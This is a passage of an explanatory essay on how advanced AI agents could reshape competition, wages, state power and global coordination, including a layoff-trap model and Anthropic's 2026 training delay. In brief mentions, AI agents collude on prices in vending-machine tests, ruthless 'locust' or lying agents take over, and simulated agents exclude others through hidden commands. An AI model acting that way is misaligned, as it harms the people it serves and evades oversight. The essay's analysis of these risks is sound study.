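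New abilities also spread fast. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models that run on a home computer's graphics card trailed by a year or less.

Falling prices for AI agents help most with tasks that have a fixed difficulty. An agent good enough to cancel a subscription or fill in a benefits form will still be good enough next year, when it costs a fraction as much. But in a negotiation, an agent's value depends on how good the opposing agent is. A person who always uses last year's best model may lose to firms that always use this year's, even though both agents improve every year.

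Companies that sell agents have reasons to keep some of the gap between basic and better ones. They can offer a basic agent for free to attract users and charge more for better reasoning or for running many agents at once. Sharp and colleagues therefore expect basic agents to become widely available while inequality persists in the most valuable uses. Cheap models also do not give a small firm the private data or access to other companies' systems that a large firm's agents may have.

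The size of the eventual gap depends on whether people can reinvest what their agents win. A household that saves $2.45 on each of 200 purchases is $490 better off that year, but if it spends the money, it starts the next year with no added advantage. If two investors start with equal sums, and one's agent earns 7 percent a year while the other's earns 5, the first has about 76 percent more after 30 years. If the second investor gets an equally good agent after one year, the difference stays at about 2 percent.

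A four-month delay would therefore matter little if it happened only once. But an investor who can afford each new model as it appears gets a new lead every time, and can use the profits to pay for the next model or for more agents. Similarly, a large firm with a better service attracts more users, whose data can further improve its agents. Either advantage could keep growing even though everyone else's agents are only a few months behind.

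## How automation races between firms divide income

Most people live on wages and own few investments, so their share of the gains from AI depends heavily on how many workers firms still want and how much those workers are paid. A firm that keeps workers where AI would be cheaper has higher costs than rivals that automate, and may lose customers to them. Replacing workers can make products cheaper, but it also cuts the income of people who buy those products, and each firm bears only a small part of that loss.

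### Why firms might replace too many workers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that such a race can leave owners as well as workers worse off. In a simplified example, five equal firms each have a job that pays $100,000 a year and that an AI agent could do for $70,000, saving $30,000. A worker who loses one of these jobs finds $20,000 of other income, and so has $80,000 less than before. If workers spend three quarters of their income on the five firms' products, each lost job reduces the firms' combined sales by $60,000. The firms still produce as much as before but have to sell it for less, so the whole $60,000 comes out of their profits.

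Each firm bears $12,000 of the loss. The firm that replaces its worker therefore gains $18,000, while the five firms together lose $30,000. The table shows the change in one firm's profit.

| | The other four keep their workers | The other four replace theirs |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its worker | 0 | −$48,000 |
| The firm replaces its worker | +$18,000 | −$30,000 |

Each firm is $18,000 better off if it replaces its worker, whatever the others do. All five therefore replace their workers and lose $30,000 each, as in the arms race between two states. Each firm would make the same choice even if it knew exactly what would happen.

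Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes other firms, which is $48,000 in this example. Automating would then cost the firm $60,000, including its own $12,000 loss, so it keeps its worker. Firms would still automate when the saving exceeds the full loss. If the AI cost only $10,000, the firm would save $90,000, so it would pay the tax and automate.

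### The model in full

The five-firm case leaves out differences between tasks. In the full model, each firm has many tasks, some harder to hand to AI than others, and chooses what share to automate. Firms are identical and choose once, at the same time. Wages are fixed, and owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. The sales lost for each replaced worker are

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

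where *w* is the wage, *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products, and *η* is the share of lost pay that they recover from new jobs or government support. With *N* firms, a saving of *s* per job, and a number *k* for how quickly automation gets harder,

share of jobs each firm automates = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

share that would maximise the firms' total profit = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

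The two differ by *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of firms. The table uses Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values: AI costs 30 percent of the wage, and workers recover 30 percent of lost pay and spend half their income on the firms' products.

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Workers' income compared with before | Owners' gain per original job, as a share of the wage |
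|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 76% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 53% | 63% | 4.6% |
| 7 | 65% | 55% | 1.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 51% | 0 |

In the model, when very many firms compete, workers lose almost half their income and owners gain nothing. Owners who cared only about profit would do best if they could all stop automating at 35 percent. A monopolist stops there without any agreement because it bears the whole loss of sales. But firms in the model cannot hold back products to raise prices, so the model leaves out the usual reason to fear a monopoly.

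Better AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would suit them all, so the tax would have to be higher. If an AI agent produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating, but market shares don't change when they all do it. Falling wages narrow the gap. In the five-firm case, layoffs would stop if the wage fell to $70,000, but only because a worker would then cost the same as the AI.

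Many popular policies would not change a firm's decision to automate. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not a firm has replaced them, so the firm still gains $18,000 by automating. A 30 percent tax on profits would cut that gain to $12,600, so automating would still be profitable. Sharing profits with workers helps somewhat, because workers spend part of what they receive on the firms' products, but no firm would do it voluntarily.

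An agreement would also be fragile. If three of the five firms acted together, they would take into account $36,000 of the loss from each layoff and prefer to keep their workers. But each could still gain $18,000 by breaking the agreement, and the other two firms would automate anyway. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot easily check how much their rivals automate, though that seems too strong for large layoffs, which are often public. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Enforcing an agreement is harder than monitoring it, because a firm that has rebuilt its work around AI will not readily reverse the change.

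The tax also has practical problems. A tax authority could use payroll records and audits to estimate how much a firm has automated, but a new firm that never hires people has no earlier jobs to compare against. If only one country taxed automation, firms might move their automated work abroad.

### Where the lost spending goes

When AI replaces the worker paid $100,000, the AI supplier gets $70,000 and the firm's owners keep $30,000, less whatever they lose in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider the case where owners spend part of their savings on the firms' products. With five firms, owners would have to spend $60,000 for every $30,000 they saved, which is impossible. But this calculation leaves out the $70,000 paid to the AI supplier. If the supplier, its chip suppliers and the power stations spend or invest that money, it becomes sales for some business, even if it never returns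 to these five firms.

The economist Alex Imas argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would shrink the whole economy only if the owners who receive the income that workers lose stopped both buying more things and investing. He thinks this is unlikely, because even owners who already had everything they wanted would have reason to build data centres and factories if AI made these very productive.

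Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that studying a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. But firms also pay other industries for AI, and a model of one industry cannot show which effect is larger. The trap is more convincing for a group of firms that sell to their own workers, or for a town that depends on a few employers, than for a whole country.

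Lower prices weaken the argument further. In the basic model, firms make as many products after the layoffs as before, and prices fall until customers have bought them all. Buyers save what owners lose in sales. If prices fall by a tenth, someone who kept a job at the same pay can buy 11 percent more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, which counts dollars rather than what they buy, understates the gains when AI raises output. The model is therefore better evidence about who loses income than about whether society becomes poorer.

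### Whether new work replaces the old

A laid-off worker who quickly finds an equally good job does not spend less. In the five-firm case, layoffs stop hurting the firms as a group once workers recover 60 percent of their old pay, because the sales lost per job then equal the $30,000 saved. If workers recover all of their old pay, firms automate exactly the amount that is best for them as a group. If the new jobs pay more than the old ones, firms automate too little, and subsidizing automation would make more sense than taxing it.

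History gives some grounds for optimism. The economist David Ricardo feared in the 1820s that machines would leave many workers without jobs. Imas told Patel that machines did take over most of the jobs Ricardo knew, yet the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is near its record high. As goods became cheaper, people spent the savings on services, which needed workers.

Total employment can recover after automation while the workers who lost their jobs remain poorer, as often happened in the past. Automatic switching gradually replaced American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, and many of them found other work at lower pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research finding that workers who lose their jobs tend to earn much less for a long time afterward.

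AI may also differ from earlier machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a calculator took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, whereas AI may take over both. Restrepo (2025) finds that if computers can eventually do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. People could still have jobs, even well-paid ones, because a small share of an enormous economy can be a lot of money.

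Some work might keep its value because buyers want a person to do it. In an experiment Imas described, people offered more for an art print by a human than for one by an AI, but this premium shrank when they learned there were 500 copies. A patient might similarly pay extra for a human doctor to deliver a diagnosis, even if AI did everything else.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI who joined the same interview, doubts that such work will keep labour's share high. As machines made existing goods cheaper, people found new machine-made things to buy, though a Mongolian economist in the distant past might have predicted that they would spend nearly all their money on singers once yurts, yogurt and transport became cheap enough. Neither Imas nor Trammell claims to know which effect will be larger, and Imas complains that economists lack basic data on how much people would pay to keep a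 human involved.

Another danger is that AI becomes good enough to replace workers before it is cheap enough for the savings to cover their losses. In the five-firm case, the saving of $30,000 could not compensate a worker who lost $80,000, but if the AI cost $5,000, the saving of $95,000 could. Trammell thinks this period would probably be short, because AI that can replace so many workers should also make the economy grow quickly. Imas worries more about slow losses, because a sudden jump in unemployment would probably bring emergency aid, as the pandemic did, while a gradual slide into worse jobs might not.

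In the model, support that depends on income would help more than equal payments to everyone. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, compares 24 policies and favours a negative income tax, under which the state tops up low incomes. If the state paid half the difference between a person's income and $60,000, the worker left with $20,000 would get another $20,000. Leaving aside who pays for the scheme, the firms' lost sales would fall from $60,000 to $45,000. The firms would still automate, because each would count only $9,000 of the loss.

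### Who keeps the saving

Suppose all five firms can buy the AI for $70,000 and their customers compare prices. If a firm keeps its whole saving of $30,000, a rival can undercut it, so prices fall until customers get most of the saving. If the firms collude, as some agents did in the vending-machine tests, their owners keep it instead.

Competition between the five firms is not enough to pass the saving on to customers if only one company sells suitable AI, since that company could charge $99,000 and leave $1,000 for everyone else to share. If several AI companies compete but chips are scarce, they bid up the price of chips, and the saving goes to whoever owns them. The same applies to electricity and to land with a good power connection. Competition passes a gain along until it reaches either the owner of something that nobody can quickly make more of or the customer.

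Chips may currently be such a bottleneck. Patel observes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips now exist. For most of the history of computing, the price of a calculation fell quickly because factories increased the supply of computing power faster than people found valuable uses for it. If chip production catches up with demand again, more of the gain will go to firms that use AI and to their customers. Nobody can produce much more land, so it could remain a bottleneck.

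Expensive chips benefit workers by keeping AI expensive. Under Restrepo's result, if doing a certain job for a year takes 10,000 hours of chip time at $3 an hour, a person can earn about $30,000 for the same work. If chip time falls to $1 an hour, the wage falls to $10,000. Cheaper computing moves income from chip owners to consumers, but it also lowers the wage of anyone who competes with the chips. A pensioner with savings would gain, but an office worker without savings might not.

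Lower prices for what AI produces do not help people much if other prices rise. Mohseni worries that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, as do Kulveit and colleagues. If a household spends 40 percent of its budget on housing and energy, and those prices double while all others halve, the same purchases cost 10 percent more.

Differences in saving could concentrate ownership further. Trammell argues that people who never feel they have enough capital will save more than people who would rather spend, and will eventually own most of the wealth. This can happen even if the savers have no better skills or agents than anyone else. The process resembles the selection among AI agents described earlier, but it selects among owners.

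Labour can receive a smaller share of income and still be paid more in total. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the United States up to 2030. It was published through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI.

| Scenario | Economic growth | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | AI adds less than half a percentage point | Unemployment rises by a tenth of a point |
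| Substantial | GDP is 8 percent higher by 2030 | Employment in cognitive work falls by 4 percent |
| Extreme | Growth reaches 15 percent a year | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total pay would still rise if output grew by more than a third, which takes just over two years at 15 percent a year. But incomes would differ greatly between people who kept their jobs and people who could not find one. Korinek and colleagues do not present any of their scenarios as a forecast. The typical answers in their survey of American adults fit the substantial scenario.

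### When states and firms no longer need people's work

If wages fall, people could live on state payments or on shares in AI companies. Both depend on governments continuing to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have done so partly because they needed people, and that this need matters more than elections do.

The state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its police and army, so it has reason to educate them and keep them healthy. This need also limits how badly a government can treat people, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does most of the work and provides most of the security, the state has much less to lose by ignoring them. For example, if a general strike halves the taxes that workers pay, a government that gets 60 percent of its revenue from workers loses 30 percent of its revenue, while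 one that gets 10 percent from them loses 5 percent.

Competition pushes even well-meaning governments to replace people with AI. A country that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that does not, just as a firm that keeps its workers may lose customers. Firms that profit from automation can also spend some of those profits lobbying against limits on it. People can lose influence in these ways even if no AI seeks power or disobeys anyone.

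Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to that of "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. Redistribution could make the problem worse, because the state has economic power over people who live on its payments, and those people have lost the power that came from paying taxes.

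Norway shows that this outcome is not inevitable. It became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, probably in part because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. Retired people in many countries also receive large pensions without working, because they vote. These examples show that institutions can protect people whose work the state does not need. In both cases, however, other people still did the state's work, and they had ties to the public that an automated police force lacks, since they had parents and expected to grow old themselves.

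Owning capital might protect people better than receiving government payments. Imas told Patel that relying on a government cheque would be dangerous because so much would depend on who was in power, and saw an advantage in giving everyone property rights in capital. A government can cut a benefit more easily than it can confiscate shares that millions of people own. But it can still confiscate them, and shares in the wrong companies could become worthless.

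People might also notice what is happening and stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios such as this one, which it says all assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Voters could interrupt that advance. Imas mentioned an argument by Andy Hall that even a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment would transform politics. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each step may look like an improvement, with better public services and less crime, so that resistance comes late.

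The argument is strongest as a warning about timing, because people have the most power to secure votes, property and limits on automated policing while governments still need their work. No modern state has been able to do without its people, so nobody knows how well laws and elections would hold up in a state that could.

### What American data show so far

For more than a century, about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to labour, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Some economists think this share has fallen over the past 20 or 30 years, but Imas cited research that finds no fall once economists apply the same accounting rules throughout.

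AI could reduce labour's share of income without any layoffs, by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and build data centres. Even a clear fall in that share would therefore not prove that AI was replacing workers.

Employment figures are more direct evidence. Imas said in June 2026 that Yale's Budget Lab had found almost no effect of AI on employment, except perhaps slightly slower growth in jobs for junior programmers.

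Employers' announcements suggest a larger effect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite press reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, with AI named as a main cause in more than half of the cases. But such announcements are weak evidence, because a firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut jobs to look up to date.

Economists also disagree about whether AI has reduced employment among young workers. A 2025 Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records and data from Anthropic to argue that it has for people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. The blog post *Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI* disputes this and argues that economists are looking for these workers in the wrong places.

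None of this shows that the layoff trap has begun. Its distinctive sign would be profits falling during mass layoffs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March 2026 that layoffs had not yet been large or fast enough to cause this. They describe the trap as a weakness in the economy rather than a current crisis.

Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure, so the early effects may not appear in job counts. A firm that could replace an accountant with an AI agent might instead keep the accountant and offer a smaller raise, leaving employment figures unchanged.

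## What could limit competition, and the risks of central control

Firms may replace workers with AI because they fear their rivals, even when this leaves all the firms poorer, and governments may replace soldiers because they fear their neighbours. A government can restrain such competition within its own country, for example by taxing automation, but no authority can do this for every country. Assadi argues that people could still choose their long-run future if there were a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong defensive advantage. None of these would guarantee that people make that choice, since even a world government might let competition continue unrestrained.

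### A world government

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. A world government would have that monopoly everywhere, including in any settlements in space. It could forbid practices that help whoever adopts them but do lasting damage. For instance, if it banned armies of AI agents, a country could safely obey because the government would also disarm its neighbours.

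Present international bodies cannot enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds help from those it believes are seeking nuclear weapons, but it cannot use force against them. Assadi thinks a world government might develop if such bodies gained the power to enforce their decisions. It might also come from a movement that nobody expects. In the year 600, someone wondering whether one state would come to rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires. The Muslim state that soon conquered most of the region did not yet exist.

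A country could also conquer the others after growing much faster than they did. The industrial revolution began in Britain and raised the country's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95 percent. That seems too high, because Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15 percent to about 76 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require a 108-fold relative rise.

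Even a huge economic lead might not be enough. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

The main reason to doubt this condition is that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Political units of every size, from bands of foragers to superpowers, have had rivals, although their growth over time might suggest that a world state comes next. A world government might also collapse. Even if it lasted a million years before splitting into competing states, it would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that Earth can support life.

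### Agreements that have worked

Separate powers can sometimes limit competition without a common government. Fishers in Alanya did so by taking turns at numbered fishing spots. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have also long protected shared land from overuse, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines have shared scarce water.

As an example of agreement among states, Assadi cites CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase them out, and largely succeeded. But CFCs had substitutes, and no country could hope to dominate the others by secretly making more CFCs. Advanced AI may offer a much larger reward for cheating, which would make the usual problems of hidden information and broken promises harder to solve.

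### When holding is easier than taking

A community that can protect what it has with a small share of its resources does not need to keep up with its rivals. Suppose it has 100 units of resources and uses 10 for defence, and an attacker would need to use 50 times as much as the defender to win. The attacker would then use 500 units to gain fewer than 100. Even a rival with 10,000 units would do better to leave the community alone. The community's members could work short days or keep human officials without risking their independence.

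Assadi sees a possible precedent in the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the major continents but could not reach the most remote islands for a long time. Some Andamanese still live by hunting and gathering.

The example also shows that the defender's advantage has to be stable as well as large. Distance protected the islanders only until ships improved. In the calculation above, a new weapon that let the attacker win with only five times the defender's resources would reduce the amount needed for conquest to 50, and attacking would become worthwhile. A community that had ignored its rivals for a century might have no defence against such a weapon.

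Protection from competition also has to cover everything the community needs. Barriers to outside competitors do not help people who import their energy if richer rivals outbid them for it.

Groups that are not yet safe from attack might compete hard for now and pursue what they value once they are safe. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano have explored this idea. Assadi doubts that people would give up present consumption for such distant benefits. Competition could also change a group's values before the group reaches safety.

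### Whether defence would win in space

Distance in space might eventually protect societies from each other, as isolation once protected the Andamanese. Assadi cites Toby Ord's work on the expansion of the universe, which will take tens of billions of years to carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. This would completely protect each group from the others, but not rivals within the same group.

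What happens before then depends on how hard it is to attack a settled star or galaxy. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people often are that defence will have the advantage in space. If they are wrong, peaceful agents will need large arsenals to defend against locusts. A treaty could not end that arms race, because locusts would be happy to keep building weapons.

The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who gave an 80 percent chance that defence will have the advantage was making a personal judgement, with no calculation behind it. The commenter's conclusion that unchecked locusts would destroy only about a fifth of the future's value also assumes that locusts do little damage wherever defence is strong. But defence protects only what someone already holds. In Hanson's model of space colonisation, whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it, and the race at the frontier still burns nearly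 everything. Locusts might therefore claim a large share of the empty galaxies even if nobody could take a galaxy by force.

The commenter agrees that people would need serious safeguards if defence turned out to be weak, or until they knew whether it was. The commenter also raises the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space changes to a more stable state and destroys everything the change reaches. If an agent with few resources could set it off, defending one's own territory would be useless, and someone would have to police all of space.

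### Separate markets for AI agents

Governments and companies could also limit competition in the markets where AI agents deal with one another. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call a set of such markets a "sandbox economy". They distinguish economies that someone plans from those that arise spontaneously as people adopt agents. They also ask how permeable a sandbox economy is, meaning how much it and the human economy can affect each other. The table gives an example of each combination.

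| | Mostly sealed off | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A test market in which agents trade with play money | A market with its own rules in which agents buy real goods for their users |
| Spontaneous | Agents trade mainly with one another because dealing with people is impractical | Agents simply join the existing economy |

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to join the existing economy unless someone intervenes. They worry most that a crisis among agents could then spread to people. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs apparently set off a sudden collapse in share prices. AI agents can make thousands of decisions before a person notices a problem, so safeguards have to be ready in advance.

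One safeguard would be a separate currency for agents, with human supervision of exchanges into ordinary money. If that currency became worthless, a household that kept 2 percent of its savings in it would lose only that share, while a household that had been free to convert all its savings and had done so would lose them all.

Sealing the market completely would make it useless, since agents could not book a hotel room or pay for electricity. No single company decides how open the market becomes. Each company gains by connecting its agents to the markets where customers are, even if all of them would be safer with more separation, so separation would need a law or an agreement.

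### Equal budgets for unequal agents

People with better agents get better deals, and the designers of a planned market could try to reduce this advantage. Tomašev and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed judging whether a division of resources is fair by imagining an auction in which everyone starts with equal money. Under their proposal, every user would receive the same amount of agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, access to datasets and priority for urgent tasks.

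The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and the market offers ten hours of computing and ten dataset licences at 10 credits each. If one user needs only computing and the other needs only data, each buys everything they want and neither envies the other. Now suppose the first user wants both and starts with 150 credits, while the second has 50. The first could buy all the computing and half of the licences. The second would get only five licences and would prefer the first user's purchases.

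Equal budgets do not guarantee equal results. If one agent works twice as fast as another, its user gets twice as much done with the same computing time. Tomašev and colleagues accept that better agents may also bid more cleverly. People who have no agent, or do not want one, would need some other way to be heard. Equal shares can also reduce the total benefit, a loss economists call the price of fairness.

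The exchange rules matter here too. If users can buy extra credits with dollars, the rich will soon have larger budgets again.

### Knowing whose agents they are

Equal budgets would also fail if they went to agents instead of people. At 100 credits per agent, a user could run 1,000 copies of an agent and collect 100,000 credits. The market therefore needs a way to link each agent to the person it acts for. Tomašev and colleagues suggest credentials, registration and monitoring, partly to keep outside agents from interfering in local markets.

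They also want markets to record who contributed to a result. If a user's agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, each should receive credit for its part. The same records could help a court decide who is liable when a job goes wrong, because the user usually sees only the first agent. A law would still have to settle whether an agent's user or its developer pays.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents that had no instructions to imitate a market. In such a world, an agent can redistribute resources or shut another agent out of production with a short software command that contains no economic language. Reading agents' messages is therefore not enough to supervise a market, and the paper recommends also auditing the mechanisms that control production and exclusion.

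Registration could also make it possible to limit copying. Carlsmith lists limits on reproduction and growth among the possible ways to contain locusts. A cap on copies would slow selection among registered agents, but it would not limit copies on hidden computers or in countries without a cap.

### One company slows down

Late in 2026, Anthropic provided a small test of whether a leading competitor can slow down without waiting for its rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that competitive pressure keeps every company and country from slowing down alone. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress.

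On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained numbers that a thief would need to run it. No incident had forced the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects.

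Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low.

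Both descriptions could be right. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. A product could come out six weeks late while the discoveries that lead to more dangerous models come only a few days late.

The episode shows that a leading company can postpone an important project without a law or treaty requiring it. Investors did not obviously punish the company. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*), though one morning's price is weak evidence.

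However, the pause does not show whether Anthropic would hold back if it had much to lose. If the delay set its research back by only a few days, the company gave up little, and it might act differently if a rival were about to overtake it. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders cannot determine.

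The estimate of two to three days also doesn't account for how Anthropic uses the time. If Anthropic uses it to improve security and this prevents the theft of a powerful model, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The table shows the AI Futures Project's median estimates, which assume the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

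| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A repeated wait delays progress more than one late training run because it slows every round of improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence, which arrived 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this is not independent confirmation. They explain that the delay is fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

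Amodei hopes that competition itself will spread good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work well for practices that attract staff or customers. It is less likely to persuade companies to slow down, because a rival may gain more by using the time to catch up.

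Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused model training in 2026, but only after a security breach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic had said that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

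Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much AI development needs to slow. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first.

### The case against strong limits

Limits that bind everyone need an authority to enforce them, and that authority could become a tyranny. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that a worldwide tyranny might be much more stable than a national one. Its rulers would see no freer country whose success might make them doubt their own system. With no foreign rivals to fall behind, they could also let science and the economy stagnate. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help them, because following the rule "Avoid all change" is easier than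 working out which changes threaten the regime.

Some technologies that could help humanity choose its future would also help a tyrant. Assadi mentions medicine that prevents ageing, which could let leaders stay in power indefinitely. AI systems whose goals never change could enforce cruel laws as reliably as good ones.

Even a well-meaning world government could decay. Hanson observes that organisms, legal systems, software and firms all tend to deteriorate with age. When a firm deteriorates, a competitor can replace it, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it.

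A single government's mistakes would also be harder to notice and correct. Suppose any government has a 20 percent chance of adopting a harmful rule about AI. Among ten independent states, an average of two would adopt one, and they could learn from the other eight. A single government would have the same 20 percent chance, but if it adopted a harmful rule, everyone would live under it and nobody could point to a country that does better.

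Smaller limits can protect companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, especially as Anthropic is winning the race. Suppose safety assessments cost every developer $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with $20 million would spend half. Exempting small developers would help until one of them wanted to build a leading model.

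Attempts to limit competition may also fail. Assadi points out that if competitive pressure shapes history more than leaders' decisions do, a decision by leaders to stop competition is less likely to work.

### Too little control or too much

Carlsmith sees a trade-off between these dangers and those of unlimited competition. With too little control, locusts or other ruthless agents may take over. Preventing this could mean forbidding people to create certain kinds of mind, or restricting growth, technology and military power. Carlsmith compares such a policy to Cronus in Greek myth, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

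People who favour more control tend to imagine the version they would like best, but the one they get may be much worse. Even a good authority would find it very hard to foresee conflicts within its own ranks and stop selection from favouring the love of power, while still letting people learn and change their minds. Refusing all control is also risky, because a world in which anyone can make a catastrophic weapon may need similar restrictions whether or not locusts exist.

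The invented figures below show how the trade-off might work. They treat the two dangers as independent.

| | Chance that competition ruins the future | Chance that the authority becomes a tyranny | Chance of avoiding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| A ban on locusts only | 15% | 5% | 81% |
| A powerful world government | 5% | 30% | 67% |

In this example, the world government removes most of the danger from competition but still does worse than no limits. It would do better than no limits if its chance of becoming a tyranny were below about 26 percent. The narrow ban does best because it removes half the danger from competition and carries a small risk of tyranny.

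An audience member at Carlsmith's talk proposed something like the narrow ban, allowing every kind of value except those of locusts. Carlsmith agreed this would help if only a few kinds of value caused the problem, but said people would first have to check the other ways good values might lose. Agents that lie, for example, might win without being locusts, and a ban that covered every such advantage would no longer be narrow.

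Limits also differ in how easily people can reverse them. If a 60-day waiting period does more harm than good, a legislature can repeal it, but a world government that has disarmed everyone else could refuse to give up its power even if it had clearly failed.

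## How well the outcome can be forecast

Whether strong limits on competition are worth their risks depends partly on how likely an evolutionary future is without them. Assadi gives no figure for this probability, but offers a way to calculate its minimum from the three conditions that could prevent such a future.

### A lower bound

The probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

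Someone who puts the chance of failure at 0.5 for each of the three conditions gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 13 percent. Someone who puts the chances at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gets about 50 percent. These numbers only illustrate the method.

The result is a lower bound because competition could shape the future even if one of the conditions held. For example, if the bound is 50 percent and competition also shapes the future in a fifth of the cases where some condition holds, the total is 60 percent.

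The bound also depends on the assumption that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future if all three conditions failed. Assadi finds it hard to see what else could, but that doesn't prove nothing could. Competition might lead to an outcome that people would have chosen anyway, as Millidge's account of cooperative values suggests. If there were a 30 percent chance of this when all three conditions failed, the bound would fall from 50 to 35 percent.

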